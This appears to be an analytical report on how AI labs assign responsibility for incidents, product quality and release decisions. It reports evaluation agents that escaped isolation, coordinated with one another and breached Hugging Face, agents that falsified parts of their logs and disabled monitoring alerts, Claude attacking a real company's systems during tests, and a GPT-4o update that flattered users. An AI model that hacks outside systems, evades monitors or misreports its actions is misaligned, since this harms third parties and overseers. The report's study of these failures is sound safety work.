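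OpenAI learned of its own role in the attack almost by accident. It contacted Hugging Face to get the exposed credentials cancelled, and found out that they had already been cancelled because someone had used them in it (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

It is still unclear who could have overruled the on-call staff and stopped the evaluation in June. OpenAI has since promised to specify who decides whether to pause activity, isolate systems, notify other organisations and approve a restart. This suggests that it was unclear before who had this authority, or at least that responders did not know the rules well enough to use them.

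### What the outside investigators examined

The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two employees of METR, which evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, all of which OpenAI had intended to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

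The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and the earlier incidents in training. Their report is therefore good evidence about how the agents behaved, but it can't establish why managers missed the warnings.

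The incident shows how a poor test can become a security problem. Many agents joined the message board after getting stuck on tasks that nobody could have solved as intended. OpenAI later found that none of its models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, about 22%. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The people who judge whether a test measures skill accurately may not see containment as their job, but removing the impossible tasks would have given the agents less reason to look for a way out.

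The investigation also raised doubts about the logs. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts, for example to make it appear that they had run a different command. OpenAI studied its own records and reported that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors used. The two findings are hard to reconcile from the published accounts. To resolve such a disagreement, a lab needs a record that the agents cannot change, and someone outside the evaluation team who is responsible for it.

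The security research firm IANS was more critical of management. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), it described significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance, and warnings that staff missed despite evidence of suspicious behaviour. IANS relied on OpenAI's own report, so its account adds a professional judgement but no new facts.

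### California's allegations and OpenAI's reply

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sent OpenAI a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. He sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It attributes this to a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations.

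The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number would be alarming if most cases resembled the Hugging Face attack, but much less so if it included every agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page. The complaint describes some of the other incidents as attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents the company knows about.

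The state's complaint stresses that OpenAI recognised its loss of control only after hearing from Hugging Face, while OpenAI's report stresses that the company's own alert on 19 July started the investigation that led it to contact Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI discovered its role a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major lab had identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI had cooperated constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices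 and give up any profits from those he considers unsafe. If the case proceeds, emails and testimony could show who received the warnings and what they were allowed to do.

### When another firm builds the test

In Anthropic's incidents, an outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two firms and says neither knew that the connection was open.

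Critical information was lost in a handover between companies. Whoever wrote the prompt relied on a network setting that somebody else controlled. In one test, Irregular gave a fictional target the same name as a real company's website. Claude could not reach the fictional target, so it found the real company online and attacked it in four runs. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. The false statement in the prompt probably made things worse, because it gave the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

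Nobody at either firm noticed at the time. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, Anthropic began to search its records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had found the three cases, the earliest from April, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. US Representative Casar's office complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its systems would ever have caught the incidents on their own. The first search missed the fourth case, which dated from January and came to light only in August.

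Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations, but for the most part it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The first three cases involved six runs out of 141,006. If reviewers read a random 1% of the transcripts, they had about a 6% chance of including even one of the six:

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

With a 10% sample, the chance rises to 47%. Reviewers would also have to recognise what they were reading.

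In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which would have made the staff who manage test environments and contractors responsible for most of the repair. After a longer investigation, Anthropic changed its view and concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, because they tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and recklessness in pursuing their task. The teams that train Claude therefore had work to do as well. A lab that settles on one explanation too early may assign the whole problem to one team and miss the work that other teams need to do.

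A contract that forbids internet access would not cover every test. In August, the UK's AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which evaluators had deliberately given it access. Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When two organisations share a test, they have to agree in advance who checks the network, who watches the runs and who can stop them.

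Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible rule for a lab, because only the lab can refuse to hand over a model whose safeguards are off. But the contractor is still responsible too, and a contractor that expects the lab to check everything may check less.

### Repairs at Anthropic

Anthropic's largest reorganisation of this work began before the July disclosures. In early April, its security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, with authority to put it ahead of other work, including research. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pre-training and reinforcement learning, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before its members could return to their usual work, and most had done so by early summer, according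 to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The effort moved 150 people and let the security team claim other departments' time, an authority that safety staff often lack. Even so, Anthropic acknowledges that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run with outside firms. The engineers worked on the company's own systems, but the July incidents occurred in an environment that belonged to someone else.

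Anthropic had a similar problem with its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. It froze changes to them for about a month from April and flagged more than 10% for faults such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating. Their owners had to fix the flagged environments and have them certified again. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

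After the July incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations and, briefly, internal ones. It built a monitor that blocks an attempt to escape a sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it follows internally too:

- Keep the sandbox off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
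- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins.
- Check that each task has a solution.
- State in the prompt which systems and actions are allowed.
- Monitor every run live, and end it if the model goes beyond its limits.

Several of these steps would have helped in July. A check before each evaluation could have found the open connection, and live monitoring could have ended the attacks early. Each practice still needs a named owner, or Anthropic and its contractor could each assume the other had done the check.

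### Repairs at OpenAI

OpenAI paused some of its training while it rebuilt its research environment. High-risk code must now run in more strongly isolated virtual machines, with separate network controls around the sandbox and the cluster. The company is restricting or replacing shared services so that a flaw in one does not give access to everything else.

It also extended the monitoring of models' reasoning. Monitoring software must now cover all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations, including internal ones, in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, it must also cover all other tool use.

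The most important organisational change is a set of time limits for responding to alerts. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue. If these limits had applied to the cybersecurity alert on 19 July, responders would have had to pause the runs by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the stored secrets.

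The June alert is a harder test of the new rule. It was genuine, so a responder could not honestly have dismissed it as false, and the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed it as severe. But a responder who saw only hacking during a hacking test, where hacking is expected, might have classed it as less severe. OpenAI is writing criteria for severity, and whoever sets them will decide in advance whether many future alerts require a pause. OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must take part in a response.

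### Whether the repairs worked

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It tested this on records of the incident, after using hindsight to improve its detection of that kind of behaviour. The result shows that the old gap in coverage mattered, but it is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a new failure or that the person on call would respond correctly.

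Anthropic's results were more mixed. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents, but a new type of monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review, and found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. This is reassuring about the past, although Anthropic used its own model for the review.

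Outside confirmation is still limited. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's repairs. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

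Later evidence from OpenAI supports that doubt. In early October, the company reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's account of California's lawsuit. Agents had already obtained credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors in July, so OpenAI had known for more than two months that its monitoring was a target. It may still have found the October weakness by looking harder, before it caused damage. The owner of a monitor needs authority over the systems the monitor depends on, including the power to deny other teams' agents access to them.

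## Product and who owns the behaviour of a released model

Most people use a frontier model through a product such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The product owner decides which features the product has, what it costs, when it launches and which settings customers get by default. The trainers decide how the model tends to answer. Customers see only the combined result, so when it is bad they can't tell which group caused the problem, and sometimes the company can't either.

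### Several ways to change the same answer

If customers complain that a coding tool writes too much, the trainers can teach the model to write less. Product staff can change how the tool displays the model's reasoning, or add an instruction to the system prompt, the text that a product puts before every conversation. Anthropic used all three methods on Claude Opus 4.7, a wordy model it released in April 2026, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

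Retraining changes the model in every product that uses it, including those built by customers. A system prompt affects only one product, but it can undo some of what the trainers achieved. Anthropic added an instruction to one system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no harm. Engineers later ran broader evaluations, removing lines from the prompt one at a time to compare results, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6.

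Default settings chosen by product staff can matter as much as training. Anthropic's models can think for longer before they answer, which usually improves the answer but takes more time and uses up the customer's allowance faster. In March 2026, Claude Code's product staff lowered the default level of thinking from high to medium. Most users stayed on medium, even after Anthropic added notices explaining how to change it.

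### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times, reconstructed the decision to release the update from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

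The problem began in post-training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory, and used fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

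An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Two new signals, both based on what users like, give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the lab adds one new signal with 20% of the total weight, the honest answer still wins:

honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

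flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

If it adds both signals, at 20% each, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two researchers who had each tested one signal would each have reported that their signal was safe to add.

OpenAI did test the combined model before launch.

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
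| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| A/B test | How a small group of real users responded | Users liked it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model felt right in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Flattery and excessive agreement | None in the launch process |

An A/B test gives some users a new version and compares their behaviour with that of users who keep the old one. OpenAI A/B tested a handful of candidates that had scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH performed best. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

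Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried the update, HH, and thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had scored well. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The people who approved the launch therefore put the A/B results ahead of the judgement of Model Behavior, the team that knew most about tone. In RACI terms, OpenAI consulted the team but ignored its advice. Neither account names the people who approved it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but that doesn't establish that he personally overruled the team.

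It is also unclear how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. OpenAI's Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for it, although Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

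### What a usage comparison can miss

A company can easily detect a small change in popularity with an A/B test. Suppose 10,000 people get an update and 10,000 keep the old version, and 52% of the first group return each day compared with 50% of the second. The difference is about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, so it is probably real.

Rare harm is much harder to detect. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 7 people in a group of 10,000. If an update doubled the number to 14 in another group of the same size, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. OpenAI wasn't counting such cases in April 2025. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

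OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, 25 April. Users complained immediately, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday they began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The previous version, known as GG, was also too flattering. Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had this fault. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding, which it could not easily separate from the flattery in the same model.

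The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot account for a problem that continued through the spring and summer. The cases show why a choice about tone can be a safety decision, though they don't establish how many of these people would have become ill without a chatbot.

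OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with personality, deception, reliability or hallucination (a model's invention of false facts), even when A/B test results look good. It added sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial for some updates. In its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose among several personalities. The company said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, but did not say who would approve it.

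### When Claude's answers got worse

Anthropic has published two accounts of declines in quality that the trained model did not cause. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that deliver Claude's answers to customers.

On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which accidentally misrouted more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

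About 30% of people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a low error rate can reach many customers. At a constant 0.8%, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one error, if errors were independent:

1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 30%

Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, later messages usually went there too, so some users got a long series of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

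Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other was in software that prepares the model's code for Google's chips, and it sometimes excluded the most likely next word from Claude's options. Engineers had unknowingly hidden that bug since December 2024 with a workaround for a related fault, and exposed it when they removed the workaround.

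Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's server change. The engineers who made the change and the staff who read the complaints each had part of the explanation.

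The second account covers March and April 2026, when Claude Code users complained for weeks about worse answers. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default thinking effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| Clearing of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper, faster restarts | A bug cleared it at every turn, so Claude became forgetful |
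| Limits on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers | Coding quality fell |

The changes did not affect Anthropic's API, so anyone who tested the models through it would have found nothing wrong. The faults affected different customers at different times, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Many staff used a test version of Claude Code instead of the one customers had. The reasoning bug had passed human review, automated review and several kinds of software test, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

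Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The Decoder linked the problems to an industry-wide compute shortage. Anthropic said it lowered the thinking effort to shorten waits and make usage limits last longer. Those reasons are consistent with a shortage, but the company did not say it was trying to save compute.

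Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. Lowering the default effort left the models unchanged, so the statement could be true while most Claude Code users got weaker answers. Someone responsible only for the model could honestly report that its quality had not fallen. Neither of Anthropic's accounts names a person responsible for the quality of what the customer receives, though the company may have one.

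In September 2025, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use. Six months later, its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem at first, so the earlier fixes either did not cover the product's settings or were not sensitive enough. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised to release changes more gradually if they might make Claude less intelligent, and to have more staff use the public version.

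### Who may edit the instructions

OpenAI's Sunday-night repair shows why product staff need to be able to edit a system prompt quickly, but this ability is dangerous if a single employee can use it without approval. Early on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to direct its answers on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, users noticed the problem and xAI fixed it within hours.

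xAI already required a review of changes to the prompt. In a statement that VentureBeat quoted, the company said that someone had circumvented the process. It promised further checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, a monitoring team on duty at all hours, and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

After an earlier unauthorised change in February, Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder reported that xAI blamed that change on a former OpenAI employee. Two such incidents in three months suggest a weakness in xAI's controls as well as misconduct by individuals. xAI did not explain how the person responsible for the May change had gained so much access unnoticed.

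A written rule requiring review does little if one person can still publish a change alone. The platform owner can enforce the rule by making the software reject any change that a second person has not approved. For emergencies, the lab could let one person on duty restore an earlier approved prompt without a second approval, but still require one for new wording. xAI's decision to publish its prompts helps outsiders notice changes only if the published text matches what the product uses.

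### OpenAI's product leadership from Simo to Brockman

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it was hiring Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart, to lead its products as CEO of Applications, reporting to Altman. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that the job brought together the business and operational teams "responsible for how our research reaches and benefits the world". Research, compute and safety systems continued to report directly to Altman, according to VentureBeat, so no one below him had authority over both the models and the products.

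Simo, by then CEO of AGI deployment, went on medical leave in April 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, took over her product work, at first temporarily and soon officially, while still overseeing the construction of computing infrastructure. The Indian Express' *OpenAI looks to bring ChatGPT, Codex under one product team* reported that he planned to combine ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API under one core product team. Thibault Sottiaux, who had led Codex, took charge of that team. Turley moved to business products, and Ashley Alexander, a former Instagram vice president, took over consumer products.

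In July, Simo said she would not return, though she remained an adviser. *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026) called this a huge loss for the company. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not plan to replace her and that CNBC described Brockman as the company's new second-in-command.

When the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, left in August after less than a year, Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) described Brockman as consolidating more operating responsibility around himself. An unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) said he was meeting more customers and teams than ever. Another described that summer's departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Anonymous insiders' accounts are weak evidence of how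 well their colleagues performed, but the shift of formal responsibility to Brockman is clear.

### Whether product needs its own chief

The simplest argument for a separate product chief is that a chief executive who also runs research and negotiates for chips has little time for product decisions, such as how long users should wait for an answer. When OpenAI announced Simo's job, Altman wrote that each of the company's main activities could be a large company of its own.

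Users also benefit when someone senior represents them. Turley recalled that in early 2023, when he began measuring how often people used ChatGPT, colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used it. Researchers who think that way may neglect slow replies, confusing settings and bills. Dewatripont and Tirole's theory of advocates supports giving product and safety separate spokespeople. But the theory requires an impartial decision maker, and Model Behavior was arguing against the measures ChatGPT's managers used to judge success.

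The strongest objection to a separate product chief is that much of a product's behaviour comes from a model she doesn't control. If ChatGPT flatters people because of a reward signal, a product chief without authority over training is accountable for a result she could not prevent. If she has that authority, she may change the model to suit ChatGPT's consumers in ways that harm software companies using the same model. A separate chief also adds a handover between research and product.

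Brockman's arrangement avoids some of these problems. He can make the ChatGPT, Codex and API teams agree on what they need from the next model, and he can judge whether a planned feature is worth the infrastructure it requires. But because he oversees both products and infrastructure, he may settle a disagreement between them without Altman hearing about it. OpenAI made the GPT-4o decision before Simo arrived and long before Brockman took over from her, so it isn't evidence against either arrangement.

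Any product chief also needs measures of success, and usage and revenue are the easiest to count. They work fairly well when customers can recognise a fault. Claude Code's users complained about the decline before Anthropic's evaluations could reproduce it, and some stopped paying. Revenue reacts late, though, because a subscriber who gets bad answers keeps paying until she cancels.

Use is a much worse guide when people enjoy something that harms them. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already lonely or unwell may have used it more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes. But judged by usage alone, someone who spends hours a day in a delusional conversation is a better customer than someone who gets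 a good answer and logs off for a week. This is the two-task problem again, with growth as the well-measured task and the user's welfare as the badly measured one.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company looks at whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and which outside psychiatrists judged safer. Some users found it cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

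A company can attract users with faster answers or new features, but staff who are short of a growth target in December may find that a warmer, more flattering tone is the quickest way to reach it. A lab could guard against this by pairing each growth target with a limit, such as a maximum rate of sycophantic answers, and letting someone whose bonus does not depend on growth hold back any update that exceeds it. That person would also need to follow users for longer than a typical A/B test lasts, because dependence on a chatbot can take weeks to develop.

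## The decision to continue, release or stop

A release gate makes an update wait for a decision. Without that wait, the person responsible for stopping a bad update could not do so. Everyone involved needs to know who supplies the evidence, who decides and what happens if nobody decides in time.

### The parts of a gate

Suppose a lab plans to launch a coding agent. The evaluation team assembles the test results, and the product and security teams describe the safeguards. A review group reads this evidence and recommends launching, waiting or starting with fewer customers. An executive then decides, and a committee of the board can overrule the decision.

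When a head of security objects to a launch, the effect depends on what power she has. If she has a veto, the launch can't go ahead until she changes her mind or someone with the power to overrule her does so. If the executive in charge of the launch has a duty to consult her, he must hear her objection before he decides, but he may launch anyway. If she has only a right to be informed, he can decide without her and tell her afterwards. OpenAI's Model Behavior team could have stopped the GPT-4o update in 2025 if it had had a veto.

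A lab could give vetoes to several people, but it would then block more good releases too. Suppose each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of safe launches and misses 30% of dangerous ones. With three reviewers who each have a veto and make independent mistakes, the results are:

safe launches blocked: 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

dangerous launches approved: 0.3³ ≈ 3%

Reviewers who all read the same report tend to make the same mistakes, so extra vetoes usually catch fewer dangerous launches than this.

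If reviewers haven't finished by the planned launch date, the lab's default determines whether the model launches or waits. If it launches automatically, a reviewer who needs more time has to persuade someone to delay it, and the product team gains by delivering its evidence late. If it waits, the team has a reason to deliver early, but a reviewer can block the launch by doing nothing. The lab can limit that problem by passing an unfinished review to someone more senior after a set time, while keeping the model on hold.

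### Who can stop a release on paper

Frontier safety frameworks generally include conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards are inadequate, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Labs differ in who applies those conditions.

Under the rules OpenAI published in April 2025, staff compile the results of automated tests into a Capabilities Report and describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group. Early in the process, the group approves the threat models, decides whether ambiguous cases fall under the framework and can ask for deeper testing. Its final verdict, however, is only a recommendation, which leadership "can approve or reject". The group is also supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours a narrow repair over a long delay. *Top OpenAI catastrophic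 risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out that OpenAI did not name the group's members when it published the rules.

A board committee can stop a release that the chief executive wants. OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee of the board (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The committee can delay launches over safety concerns, according to Peters's *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. When OpenAI restructured, it agreed that directors must consider only its mission when they make safety decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important of 20 concessions. The committee still depends on staff to tell it about a problem in time.

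Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and, according to Anthropic (2026), last updated it in May 2026. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer have the main roles in applying it. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, requires approval from both the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, if Anthropic's reasons for going ahead rest partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the risk the company would add to what its rivals already create.

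Version 3.0 also weakened Anthropic's commitment to pause. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had already allowed for temporary protections if the company couldn't put required safeguards in place immediately. In that case, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

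Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports with its estimates of overall and marginal risk and its reasons for continuing. The two estimates can support opposite decisions. If four labs each had an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in a year, the total chance would be about 7.8%. If one lab stopped and nothing else changed, the total would fall only to about 5.9%. Anthropic could call the total unacceptable and still go ahead because stopping alone would achieve little. GovAI describes the reports as a way to warn outsiders about the overall danger even while the work continues.

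Google DeepMind's text, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), required that a response plan be "reviewed and approved by appropriate corporate governance bodies" once a model reached an alert threshold. It listed three councils as examples, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google, joined by "and/or". A council could presumably refuse, which would give someone other than the chief executive a way to stop a release, though the approval covers the response plan and not the launch itself. The text doesn't specify which council's refusal would be final.

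Meta has also published a Frontier AI Framework, which OpenAI credits as an influence on its own criteria. Outsiders know little about who at Meta, apart from its chief executive, could stop a release.

### The pauses of 2026

Several decisions in 2026 showed labs stopping work at different stages.

| Decision | Stage | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month from April | Training | Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments |
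| OpenAI withdrew a long-running model from staff before July | Internal use | The model got round restrictions |
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer | Training | The Hugging Face attack and early signs of Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September | Training and evaluation | A model in training gained limited internet access |
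| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September | Before public release | The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations |

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided job by job which could resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), safety and alignment research moved to new, more secure environments first. This reversed the usual order, since safety research is often the easiest work to postpone when teams compete for chips.

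The August pause also tested OpenAI's rule for models at the Critical threshold. Its framework requires the company to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had no such standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold. It had not finished that update when it concluded, on 7 August 2026, that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

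OpenAI paused many Astra jobs but let others continue if they met its new security requirements. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The release may be consistent with the rule, because OpenAI had by then described stronger safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the requirements when it already had a model that needed to meet them, which is when the pressure to set a convenient standard is greatest.

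OpenAI had substantial evidence for releasing Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in which they could attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

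A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 51%

OpenAI therefore also relied on automated filters, closer monitoring of risky accounts and limits on who could use Astra's advanced hacking abilities. Whoever approved the release had to judge these protections together, including whether one attack method could defeat several of them.

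The September pause followed a breach on the 20th, when a research model in training exploited a network configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected the breach, according to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet.

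### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

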